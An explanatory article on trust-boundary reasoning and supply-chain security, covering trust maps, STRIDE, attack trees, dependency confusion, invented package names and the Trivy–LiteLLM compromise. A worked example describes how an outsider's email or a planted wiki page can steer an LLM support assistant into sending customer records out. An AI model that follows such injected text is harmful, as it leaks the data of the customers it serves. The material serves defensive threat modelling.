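# Trust-boundary reasoning in security: how attackers reach a trusted component through what it trusts

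## What it means to trust a component

Trust-boundary reasoning is a way of analysing the security of a computer system. The analyst lists what a program, a machine-learning model or a security tool relies on, asks who could change each of those things, and decides which most need protection. Security engineers have done some version of this since the 1970s, at first mainly for military computers. The same reasoning applies to software that strangers help to write and to AI systems that act on text from the web.

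In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that applications use to send requests to many language models. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline (the automated steps that turn source code into a published program). They believe someone had already tampered with the scanner, which could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials when it ran, so the attackers did not need a flaw in the library itself.

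A component can be no more secure than whatever can change its behaviour. Suppose a program uses twenty outside packages, any of which could change what the program does if an attacker took it over, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that no package is compromised that year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If they are not independent, the probability may be different, but it cannot exceed 99 per cent, the probability for a single package. Programmers cannot raise that limit by writing their own code more carefully. To reduce the risk, they have to use fewer or safer packages, or limit what a compromised package can do.

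"Whatever can change its behaviour" covers more than software. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that hackers got malicious LiteLLM packages published again in October 2026, this time with compromised access tokens for GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. A token is a string of characters that lets whoever holds it act as the developer.

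### Trusted and trustworthy

In security, a component is trusted if its failure or misuse can break the security property one cares about, whether or not it deserves that reliance. The term is therefore closer to a warning than to the praise it implies in ordinary speech. A component is trustworthy if there is evidence that it deserves the reliance. A payroll clerk who can send money to any account is trusted from her first morning, before anybody knows whether she is honest. The US National Security Agency uses "trustworthy" more strictly, for a component that will not fail. Nobody can observe that in advance, so in practice the judgement has to rest on evidence.

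The distinction grew out of work on computers shared by people with different security clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, an abstract mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data. Any implementation had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

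In *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, Nibaldi (1979) gave an early definition of the trusted computing base as all the access-control mechanisms in an operating system. Nibaldi required the base to control access to its own code and private data, because its checks are worthless if other software can rewrite them. Nibaldi also advised designers to keep out any operation that security does not strictly need, since extra complexity lowers confidence in the base.

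The US Department of Defense (1985) built on this work in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which engineers call the Orange Book. It defines the trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. It also contains an early form of the principle above, that no system counts as truly secure if unauthorised people can modify the mechanisms that enforce its policy. The Department applied this principle throughout a system's life, and wanted assurance that the updates a customer receives match the master copies exactly.

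"Trusted" in "trusted computing base" means that the system depends on the base, whether or not anyone has shown that the base is sound. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the word through three decades and describes trusted components as those that "can hurt you". Engineers in the 1980s reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not. Gollmann also shows how the two ideas were later confused. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that designs security features for personal computers, defined its "roots of trust" as components that must behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour, which is the old sense of "trusted". The same definition then moves on to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, as though being trusted implied being trustworthy.

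Gollmann would rather the field stated its aims without the word "trust". The objection is fair when engineers address the public, who will hear "trusted" as a recommendation. But even with a different word, engineers would still have to judge separately whether a component is trusted and whether it is trustworthy. That distinction is central to the LiteLLM case. Trivy was trusted for as long as it ran with access to the publishing credentials, and it may well have been trustworthy too until somebody tampered with it.

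Both judgements depend on the property in question. The Department of Defense noted that one can call a system secure only with respect to a specific policy, and the same is true of reliance. A company that encrypts its backups before storing them with a cloud provider, and keeps the keys to itself, does not rely on the provider for secrecy. It still relies on the provider to keep the files available, since the provider could delete them.

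### Boundaries, authority and chains of reliance

A trust boundary is a place where data, code or requests pass between parties, or parts of a system, that we rely on to different degrees. When a visitor types an address into a shop's web form, the text crosses a trust boundary on its way to the shop's server. Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system. A Tufts University guide to it gives two examples of trust boundaries: the line between the public internet and a private network, and the line between an ordinary program's memory and the operating system's. Edinburgh Napier University's *Threat modelling* places a boundary wherever data crosses an interface and its source is at all uncertain. This test works well for network traffic, but an analyst who applies it narrowly will miss software. Engineers don't usually think of a package they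 install as input, but installing it brings a stranger's code into the machine, usually with far more power than text in a web form.

Authority is what a program or account is allowed to do, such as write a file, send mail or publish a package. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses the examples of the Unix command "sudo" and User Account Control in Windows, which give a user an administrator's rights for one task. Authority largely determines how much damage an attack can do. Gollmann points out that a flaw in code with system privileges may let an attacker take over the whole machine, while the same flaw in code with few privileges matters much less. The Orange Book similarly defines a Trojan horse as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate permissions of the process that runs it. Once running, it can use its victim's permissions without a further break-in.

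A dependency is outside software that a program needs to build or run. If a photo editor uses someone else's library to open image files, that library is a dependency. A Tufts University guide gives an example of what teams assume about their dependencies: "We assume our open-source dependencies don't have malicious code." The guide recommends checking whether such an assumption is correct and working out what happens if it isn't.

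Trust is transitive when relying on one component also means relying on whatever that component relies on. If a bank lets customers reset a password by email, the security of the account also depends on the email provider. If the email provider resets passwords by text message, the account also depends on the phone company. Cory Michal, security chief at the software firm AppOmni, described the LiteLLM attack to ITPro, in *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, as "cascading, transitive risk". This dependence extends only as far as a compromise of one component can affect the next. If the bank also requires a code from a card reader, control of the email account is no longer enough to get an attacker into the bank account.

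### Four kinds of reliance

The things a component relies on fall into four kinds, which differ in how attackers exploit them and what defenders can do.

Most directly, a component trusts the code it runs. That trust extends to its own program, its dependencies, the tools that build it, and the accounts and credentials that allow someone to publish a new version. An attacker who changes the code gets whatever authority the component has.

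A component also relies on evidence about the code it trusts. A phone installs an update because a digital signature matches the manufacturer's key, and a careful user checks a downloaded file against a published checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. These checks shift trust to whoever controls the signing key or the web page that lists the checksums, since that person can make a bad file pass.

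A component also relies on the requests and instructions it acts on. A payments program with flawless code and a valid signature will still send money to a thief if the thief can get a transfer order into its queue. The thief uses the program's authority to move money without having to change the program.

The last kind is the data the component takes as true. The Orange Book states that a trusted computing base's ability to enforce a policy depends both on its own mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. If a clerk enters "top secret" for the wrong person, the access controls will work correctly and let that person read top-secret files. A machine-learning model also relies on its training examples, which may have shaped its behaviour months before anyone put it to use.

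One item can belong to more than one kind. LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, a scanner, for evidence about whether software was safe, but it also ran Trivy as code alongside its secrets. A team that lists the scanner only as a safeguard will overlook what it could do if it were compromised. An analyst should therefore enter an item once for each way the component uses it.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

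A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the input, and the process repeats. The probabilities come from the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which developers adjust little by little during training to improve its predictions on a huge quantity of text. Further training on examples of good answers makes the model follow instructions. The operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any document either of them supplies all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which matters for security. Special markers can label the parts, and developers can train the model to give some parts priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and is not enforced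 by hardware, as the separation between programs' memory is.

A model's weights hold only information from training, so they don't include a company's current price list or yesterday's news. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such information by fetching documents for each question. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The software converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the model's input beside the question. The model answers from the combined text. Anyone who can add or edit a document in the collection can therefore put words into the model's input without touching the model.

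An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that do things outside the model, such as search a database, run a program or send an email. The model itself only produces text. When that text names a tool and its settings in an agreed format (say, the calendar tool, with a date and a list of guests), an ordinary program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The surrounding program has the authority to act, through the accounts it holds, but the text in the model's input steers how it uses that authority. That text includes whatever the tools return.

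### What the principle does not claim

Attackers also still target trusted components directly. They exploit programming errors in the component itself, guess or steal its users' passwords, and find servers that somebody forgot to secure. Dholakia and Jaff evidently took direct attacks seriously even after an indirect one, since they had outside hackers test whether anyone could attack LiteLLM's own server software without logging in. How often attackers prefer the indirect route is an empirical question, and the principle would hold even if they seldom did.

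A trusted component can safely accept some inputs from untrusted sources. The trusted computing base was valuable largely because it let engineers stop worrying about everything outside it. The Department of Defense required designers to build the base so that the parts they left out "need not be trusted to maintain protection", and expected that in the strongest products most components could be completely untrusted. Nibaldi describes how hardware can achieve this for memory. Each time a program asks for a location, the hardware looks up which segment of memory the program may use, how long the segment is and whether the program may read or write there, and it aborts the operation if the request falls outside those limits. A hostile program can therefore supply any address and still not reach another program's data that way.

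An input therefore matters to the analysis only if some attacker-chosen version of it would make the component break the property in question. Engineers can sometimes prove that no such version of a memory address exists. Such a version plainly exists for a software package that runs with its user's full permissions. Text given to a language model is harder to judge because nobody can list in advance all the sentences that might change the model's output. In that case, it is safer to assume that a harmful version exists and to look at what the surrounding program would let it do.

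## Listing everything a component trusts

A trust map is a list or diagram of everything that could alter what a component does if it changed. To make one, an analyst names the component and the harm she wants to prevent. She then draws how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries, and asks who could change the data passing along each arrow. She repeats the question for each source she finds, stopping at a limit she set beforehand.

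This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs a support assistant built on a language model. The assistant uses a staff wiki to answer customers' questions, reads incoming email, and can look up customer records and send mail. An automated pipeline builds the assistant from open-source packages and runs a security scanner during the build.

### Naming the component and the harm

The component is the whole assistant, which includes the model and the ordinary program around it that holds its accounts. The harm is that customer records reach an outsider. The choice of harm determines what belongs on the map. If the company feared an outage instead, the map would have to include the electricity supply, which can stop the assistant from answering but cannot leak customer records.

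Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* starts similarly, with the system's purpose and its assets, or things of value. There is some evidence that this order helps. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study, one that considers risk at the start of the analysis and one that leaves it to the end. Participants who began with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A case study can't rule out that the participants themselves differed, but for an analyst with only one afternoon, finding more of the high-priority threats is more useful.

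### Drawing the data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows where data comes from, what handles it and where it is stored. The diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that the designers don't control. Processes are programs that act on data, data stores hold it, and data flows are the arrows between the other three. Software designers used these diagrams long before security engineers adopted them. Security engineers add a fifth element, the trust boundary, drawn as a dashed line.

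In the example, customers and employees are external entities, the assistant is a process, and the wiki and the customer database are data stores. Arrows run from the wiki, the database and the incoming mail to the assistant, and from the assistant to the outgoing mail.

The wiki in that drawing mistakenly has an arrow leading out but none leading in. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, gives rules of thumb that would catch this. One is to avoid "magic" sources and sinks, since data has to come from somebody and go to somebody. Once the analyst adds the wiki's writers, she has to find out who they are, and they may be every employee and several contractors. Another rule requires a process between a person and a store, because data doesn't travel directly from a user's head to a disk. For the wiki, that process is the editing software, which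 checks (or fails to check) who is writing.

The analyst also needs a reason for leaving an arrow out of the diagram. The University of Minnesota's *Extra Notes on Drawing Data-Flow Diagrams* (2023) treats the absence of a flow as a design decision and tells students to ask what in the system will ensure it. Suppose the analyst draws no arrow from incoming email to the wiki, but support staff sometimes paste customers' messages into wiki pages to show colleagues how they solved a problem. The flow then exists, and outsiders can get text into the wiki by emailing support, though it may take several attempts.

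Data-flow diagrams are popular because anyone can learn them in minutes, but *Security Threat Modeling*, a position paper by Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), lists several things they leave out. The diagrams do not distinguish data that a program treats as data from data that it treats as code. They do not show when a program relies on a lower layer for protection, as a web application does when it leaves encryption to the network connection. They also do not show which machine runs what.

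The first of these gaps is serious for the assistant. An arrow labelled "customer's message" looks harmless because the notation doesn't show that the model may follow the message as an instruction. An analyst can fix this by noting beside each arrow which of the four kinds of reliance it involves: code, evidence about code, instructions or facts.

The diagram also shows only the running system. It leaves out the packages and the scanner because the build used them before the assistant started running. The analyst needs a second diagram for the build, with the source code and packages as stores, the pipeline and the scanner as processes, and an arrow from the pipeline to the machine that hosts the assistant.

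### Marking the trust boundaries

Engineers can mean different things by the dashed line that marks a trust boundary. Sion and colleagues found three meanings in use. The boundary may separate parts of a system with different levels of trust or privilege. It may record an assumption about the attacker, for instance that he can't reach anything inside the line. Or it may show deployment, such as which programs run on the same local network.

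The wiki runs on the same internal network as the assistant, so a boundary based on deployment puts the two together. A boundary based on the attacker's reach probably does too, since nobody outside the company can open the wiki. But the company relies on its database administrators far more than on a contractor who joined last week, and both can change what the assistant reads. Only a boundary based on degrees of reliance separates the wiki from the assistant. Incoming mail poses the same problem, because a message written by a stranger is already on the company's own mail server when the assistant reads it.

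In a reply to Sion and colleagues, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* proposes a fourth meaning, in which a boundary marks where some control separates principals (parties that can act, such as users or programs). An analyst who draws a boundary between the wiki and the assistant can check it by trying to name the control there. In the example there isn't one, because the assistant puts whatever the wiki returns straight into the model's input.

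People disagree about whether to examine flows that stay inside a boundary. Hernan and colleagues describe a theorist who sees no need to, since the designers trust everything inside, and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathise with both, and recommend spending most effort on the exposed flows and some on the rest. They add that the boundary may be drawn in the wrong place. In their example, a database that seemed to be on the same machine as the program using it might turn out to be on another, which would expose the flow between them.

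### Asking who can change what passes along each arrow

The usual aid at this point is STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named for the initials of six kinds of threat. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, as when an outsider writes to the assistant in a customer's name. Tampering means changing data or code without permission. Repudiation means doing something and being able to deny it, which is easy on a wiki where staff share a login. Information disclosure is the harm in the example. Denial of service means making a system unavailable, perhaps by flooding it with mail. Elevation of privilege means gaining permissions one was never given.

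Each kind of threat applies to only some elements of the diagram. In Hernan and colleagues' table, data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six. The analyst goes through the diagram element by element and asks how each applicable threat could occur.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends the checklist to AI. It classifies contaminating training data as tampering, and jailbreaking, which is persuading a model to ignore its rules, as elevation of privilege. The second classification fits the assistant well. An outsider with no right to look up customer records in effect gains the assistant's permission if his email gets the assistant to look them up for him.

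An analyst who follows the checklist mechanically may still miss this attack. When she reaches the arrow for incoming email, she asks about tampering, thinks of somebody altering a message in transit, notes that the connection is encrypted and moves on. But the attacker writes his own message, under his own name, and it arrives unaltered. For a trust map, the answer to "who can change what passes along this arrow?" therefore has to include people who are entitled to send something and can choose what it says. Microsoft's guidance acknowledges that STRIDE can miss design flaws that an analyst will find only by thinking like an attacker.

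The answers to the question for the assistant are below, each with an estimate of the working days an attacker would need to get the records out by that route.

| What the assistant relies on | How it relies on it | Who can change it | Attacker's cost (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host machine | As code | Administrators, or someone who breaks in | 60 |
| The scanner in the pipeline | As code and as evidence | Its developers, or someone who takes over their accounts | 30 |
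| An open-source package | As code | Its maintainers, or someone who takes over their accounts | 25 |
| The staff wiki | As facts and as instructions | Any employee, or someone with an employee's login | 2 |
| Incoming email | As facts and as instructions | Anyone | 0.5 |

The assistant is dangerous because it can read mail from strangers, look up records and send mail, all in one program. None of these abilities is alarming on its own, and many programs have one of the first two. Hernan and colleagues write about systems in general that nobody can yet show that parts which each resist a threat will still resist it when joined, and that joining them often breaks an assumption that one of them was built on.

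### Following the sources, and when to stop

Every entry in the table relies on something else. The wiki relies on the service that checks employees' passwords, and that service may rely on a phone company, as in the earlier bank example. A package relies on other packages. If the analyst keeps tracing these dependencies, she will reach the factory that made the processor.

There is little published advice on where to stop. Hernan and colleagues tell readers to repeat the process "until you are comfortable with any remaining threats". Two analysts with different tolerance for risk will then produce different lists, and nobody can check either one. Microsoft's guidance limits the work mainly to the system under development and whatever it directly interfaces with. That is sensible for the two-hour meeting Microsoft suggests, but it mostly leaves out transitive trust.

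A better rule sets a limit beforehand on how long an attacker would need to change a source. The company might stop at any source that would take more than 60 days to change, and at any source already on the map, so that the tracing doesn't loop forever. The phone company then stays on the map if a determined person can take over an employee's number in a week, and the processor factory drops out. This won't exclude the quickest route, because anything dropped would take longer than routes already listed. If the analyst can't estimate how long a source would take to change, she should enter the time as unknown.

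Each point where the list stops is an assumption, and somebody should write it down. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of one system. The analysts used assumptions for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further study. Such an exclusion can be reasonable when it is made and wrong a year later, for example because an internal wiki has since been opened to suppliers. A colleague can notice that the original reason no longer holds only if someone recorded it.

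### Finding the cheapest route

An attack tree arranges the entries of a trust map so that an analyst can estimate the cost of an attack. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the method in 1999. The tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, and each of these may split into further steps. The analyst estimates the cost of every step at the bottom and works upwards, taking the lowest cost where the attacker can choose between routes and the sum where he must complete several steps.

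In the example, the goal is to get customer records to an outsider, and any of the five routes is enough by itself. The cost of the goal is therefore

min(60, 30, 25, 2, 0.5) = 0.5 days.

An attacker can get the records with half a day's work by writing an email. If the company doubled the work needed to break into the host, the attacker could still get them in half a day.

Suppose the assistant would send records only to addresses that appear on a certain wiki page. The email attacker must now add his address to that page, which takes 2 days, and then send his message, which takes half a day, for a total of 2.5 days. But a planted page can contain both the address and the instruction to use it, so the wiki route still takes 2 days and becomes the fastest. The company has increased the time an attacker needs from half a day to 2 days, which is less than the 2.5 days it might have expected.

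The estimates are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on them being accurate. If the email attack were ten times as hard, it would take 5 days, and the wiki would be the fastest route at 2 days. In both cases the attacker uses text that the assistant reads rather than attacking the software.

A more problematic assumption is that the attacker wants this company in particular. Somebody who hijacks a popular package may reach a thousand companies with the same 25 days of work, or about twelve minutes per company, counting eight-hour days. For that attacker, the package takes far less work per victim than any other route. The company should therefore estimate how much work each route takes, both for an attacker who singles it out and for one who will take any victim.

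A little experimental evidence supports drawing trees. In an experiment with 63 students, Opdahl and Sindre compared trees with misuse cases, which are written descriptions of how someone might abuse each function of a system. The students appeared to find more threats with trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether those threats were correct.

### Counting dependencies

The table has one line for "an open-source package", but the assistant uses many packages, and a hijack of any of them may be enough. The calculation made earlier for twenty packages works for any number. If an attacker compromises a given package within a year with probability p, and the n packages are independent, the probability of at least one compromise is

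1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 per cent, again an invented figure, the formula gives 7.6 per cent for 79 packages and 39 per cent for 500.

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) traced the dependencies of every package in npm, the main public site for publishing and downloading JavaScript packages. It found that installing an average package meant relying on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, so nearly all of the 79 came in through other packages. The data end in April 2018, so these figures are historical.

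Newer counts vary widely, mostly because they include different things. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) studied 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and found a mean of 83.7 dependencies for npm, 80.3 for Maven (Java) and 10.2 for PyPI (Python). The npm mean is not comparable with the slightly lower 2018 figure, because Arafat included packages that only a project's own developers install, which Zimmermann and colleagues left out. It is also imprecise, because the sample had only 50 projects and the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

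*PyPitfall* (2025), which covers 378,573 PyPI packages, reports an average of 129.6 indirect dependencies per package, more than ten times Arafat's total. But the paper counts a package every time it appears in the dependency tree. In the formula, n must be the number of different packages, so this average can't be used for n.

Finished applications contain more components than single packages. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) draws on audits of 947 commercial codebases and reports a mean of 1,180 open-source components per application, up from 911 a year earlier. Black Duck sells tools for finding such components, and many of its audits are done for corporate takeovers, so the sample may not be typical. If the figure is roughly right, and each component carries the same 0.1 per cent risk, the formula gives 69 per cent.

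The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that packages are compromised independently. Packages share maintainers, and whoever takes over a maintainer's account can publish malicious versions of every package that person controls. Suppose 39 people maintained the 79 packages, with one maintainer per package, and the 0.1 per cent risk applied to each account. The probability of at least one compromise in a year would be 3.8 per cent, half the earlier figure, but a typical incident would affect two packages at once. Packages also share a registry, and an attacker who controlled it could replace all 79.

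Compromises can also spread from one package to another. Black Duck describes Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that attackers released in npm in September 2025 after tricking several maintainers into giving up their logins. It searched each developer's machine for npm credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's other packages. It compromised more than 500 packages in its first wave and nearly 800 in a second wave in November.

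The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of how often compromises will happen, but not of how many packages each will affect. If p covers every way a package can be compromised, including through a shared account or registry, the chance of at least one compromise cannot exceed n times p, however the failures are related. For 79 packages that limit is 7.9 per cent, close to the formula's 7.6. But because the formula assumes that packages fail independently, it hides the risk of many failing together. In the 2018 data, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 accounts together reached more than half of npm.

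### How much analysts miss

A trust map is only as good as the list it is built from. The best-known measurement of how completely people make such lists had discouraging results. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system over three successive years. They call the study descriptive because it measured one method without comparing it with others.

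In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had about 50 pages of documentation, lectures on the method and a catalogue of template threats arranged as trees. Two experts worked out which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and marked the teams' reports against them. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, when 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and permission checks, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31.

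Threats on such a list are therefore probably real, but the list can't be relied on to be complete. The work was slow, at 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting time spent writing up, and teams that spent more hours did not find more. The students didn't find the method hard and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Results varied widely between teams, with one finding 53 threats and missing 2, and another finding 8 and missing 52.

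Professionals might do better than these students, but the students had more training than most of Microsoft's own practitioners, who according to the study typically had two hours at most. The recall figures may also be too high, because the experts counted only threats that were in the catalogue. Still, the exercise clearly improved the students' thinking. When Scandariato and colleagues asked the third-year teams for security requirements before the analysis, every team neglected how users would prove who they were. Afterwards, the teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins.

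The choice of STRIDE variant seems to matter little. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students apply STRIDE either to each element or to the interactions between elements. They found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, but they also could not show that the two variants were equivalent.

A second team may help more. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most overlooked threats and found no particular threat that teams kept missing. If misses are scattered like that, two teams working separately will miss different threats. With a recall of 0.36 each and fully independent misses, their merged lists would cover 1 − 0.64², or 59 per cent, of the threats. Real teams miss some of the same threats, so the gain would be smaller, but no other measure discussed here seems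 likely to help as much for so little effort.

Language models are an obvious candidate for the second team, but research so far has shown little about whether they would be a good one. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar had higher recall. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. The task is also a poor test for building a trust map, because a model that can label a threat it is given may not be able to come up with that threat itself. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests whether models trained on security and telecommunications text do better than general ones, but it too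 uses a classification task, with six threats chosen in advance. A model's suggestions take little effort to collect and a person can check each one, so there is no harm in adding them to the list, but a model's failure to suggest anything more is not evidence that the list is complete.

### What to look for again

Lists of what a component trusts tend to be too short, so it helps to recheck the places that a data-flow diagram makes easy to forget. Build tools are easy to overlook because they finish their work before any customer's data moves. Zimmermann and colleagues normally excluded packages that only developers install from their counts, but had to include them to study a July 2018 attack on eslint-scope, part of a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. With those packages included, eslint-scope could affect more than 100,000 others. Code that somebody copied by hand is also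 easy to miss. Black Duck found 16 per cent of components only by matching fragments, examining compiled files or manual review, because they were not in any package list.

Caches are copies that a system keeps to save time, and people forget to list them because the original is already listed. The assistant searches an index of passages copied from the wiki, perhaps the night before, rather than the live wiki. An employee who deletes a planted page may assume the danger is over, but the assistant will keep reading the copy until the index is rebuilt. The index also has its own list of people who can write to it. The pipeline may also cache downloaded packages, and anyone who can write to that cache can change the assistant without access to the registry.

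Analysts rarely draw configuration as a separate box in the diagram because it seems to be part of the program. Hernan and colleagues remind them to list every file and registry key (a stored setting in Windows) that the program touches, and to ask whether it reads anything from its environment, the settings the operating system passes to it at startup. The assistant's standing instructions and the address of the server that runs the model are probably both in such a file. Anyone who can edit that address can send every customer's message to their own server.

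That address is a name. On the internet, the domain name system turns it into a location, so the assistant relies on whoever controls the company's domain records. An encrypted connection that checks the server's certificate limits the damage, because an attacker who redirects the name also needs a valid certificate for it. The certificate issuer then belongs on the map too. Package names also need a lookup. Of the malicious packages that Black Duck identified, 66 per cent were created to be malicious and relied on tricks such as a name one letter different from that of a popular package.

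Security products are perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the people making the list think of them as defences. A mail filter, for example, reads every message and can alter or drop it. An attacker could exploit the scanner in the pipeline, as happened at LiteLLM, with 30 days' work, half of what it would take to exploit the host that the company bought the scanner to protect.

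## Tracing the software a component runs: packages, build tools and publishing credentials

The support assistant's trust map lists estimates of 25 days for an attack through an open-source package and 30 days for one through the scanner. To check these, the analyst has to trace how outside code gets into the build, starting with the name the build uses to fetch it.

A developer gives a package manager a name such as "litellm", perhaps with a range of acceptable versions. The package manager looks up that name in a registry, then downloads and installs the package and everything it depends on. In the simplest setup, the developer specifies only the name, so whoever controls that name at the registry decides what code the developer gets.

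Installing a package can be enough to run its code. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release of an npm package from Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for code written by AI agents. The malware ran during installation, which happens on developers' machines and build servers, outside Tensorlake's isolation. A trust map should therefore include every package the build installs, even those the finished component never uses.

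### Dependency confusion

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described an attack on companies that use private packages alongside public ones. It needs no stolen password and no flaw in any package. Suppose the company with the support assistant has written a package called "helpdesk-wiki-reader", now at version 1.4, and keeps it on a private registry. The attack would go as follows.

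1. The company configures its package manager to search both the private registry and PyPI, the public registry for Python, because the assistant needs packages from both.
2. An outsider learns the private package's name, perhaps from a configuration file that an employee posted on GitHub.
3. Nobody has registered the name on PyPI, so the outsider registers it and uploads his own package as version 99.0.
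4. At the next build, the package manager finds the name in both places, takes 99.0 to be the newer version, and installs it.

Both registries work as designed. The company relied on a name that it controlled in one registry but not in the other.

Birsan tested this on companies that allowed such research, using packages that only reported where they had been installed. His code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, which shows that large companies with capable security teams had missed the problem. The share of all companies that were vulnerable can't be estimated from this result, because he looked for targets whose package names had leaked.

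The remedy is to tie each private name to the private registry, so that the package manager never looks for it elsewhere. On npm, a company can also put its packages under a prefix that only its own account can publish to. Both measures take little effort, but they must be in place on every machine that installs the packages, because an attacker can get in through a single laptop with the old configuration.

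### Package names that coding models invent

Language models that write code sometimes import packages that don't exist. An attacker who can predict one of these names can register a package under it and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The largest measurement of how often models invent package names comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, in which Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The average share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for openly available ones. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. If a model names ten packages for a project and each has an independent 5.2 per cent chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.948¹⁰, or about 41 per cent.

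An invented package name is of little use to attackers unless models repeat it. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking a model ordinary programming questions and noting which invented names recur.

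Following up on his earlier work, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered one such name, "huggingface-cli", in 2024 and uploaded an empty package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also found the name in installation instructions that Alibaba had published. Automated scanners and mirrors account for some downloads of any package, so the figure overstates the number of people who installed it by mistake.

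The models in these experiments are now old, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Even if current models invent package names less often, the risk may not be lower, because coding agents now install packages themselves. A person who types an invented name usually gets an error and looks for the right package, but an agent may try another name. Checking that a package exists doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker publishes a package under the invented name. A better control is a list of approved packages, with a person reviewing each new name before it is added, though this slows developers down whenever they want a new package.

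### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Even a package with the right name and owner can be malicious if someone else has obtained the owner's credentials. In March 2026, attackers took over the scanner Trivy this way and then, through it, LiteLLM.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the attack on Trivy, a scanner that Aqua maintains on GitHub. A service called GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for the project. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in those jobs to extract a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some that still gave the attackers access.

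On 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, and to tamper with "trivy-action", a ready-made step that other projects add to their GitHub jobs to run the scanner. Projects usually refer to such a step by a tag, a label such as "0.34.0" that points to a commit, which is one saved state of the code. The code's owner can move a tag to a different commit at any time. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags to commits containing malware (elsewhere in the same account, Aqua gives the number as 75).

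Projects that had used the same version of trivy-action for years therefore began to run new code, although nobody had changed the projects' own code. The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original commit, so the history looked normal at a glance. The first half of their 204-line script stole credentials, and the second half ran the real scan. Because the scan gave its usual results, users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

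LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI rather than GitHub Actions, so the attackers probably didn't get in through the redirected GitHub tags. The pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version, and more likely fetched one of the malicious releases of the scanner program that the attackers published on 19 and 22 March. Dholakia and Jaff also fault the pipeline for running all its steps in one environment and for permanently storing LiteLLM's publishing credentials there, where the scanner could read them.

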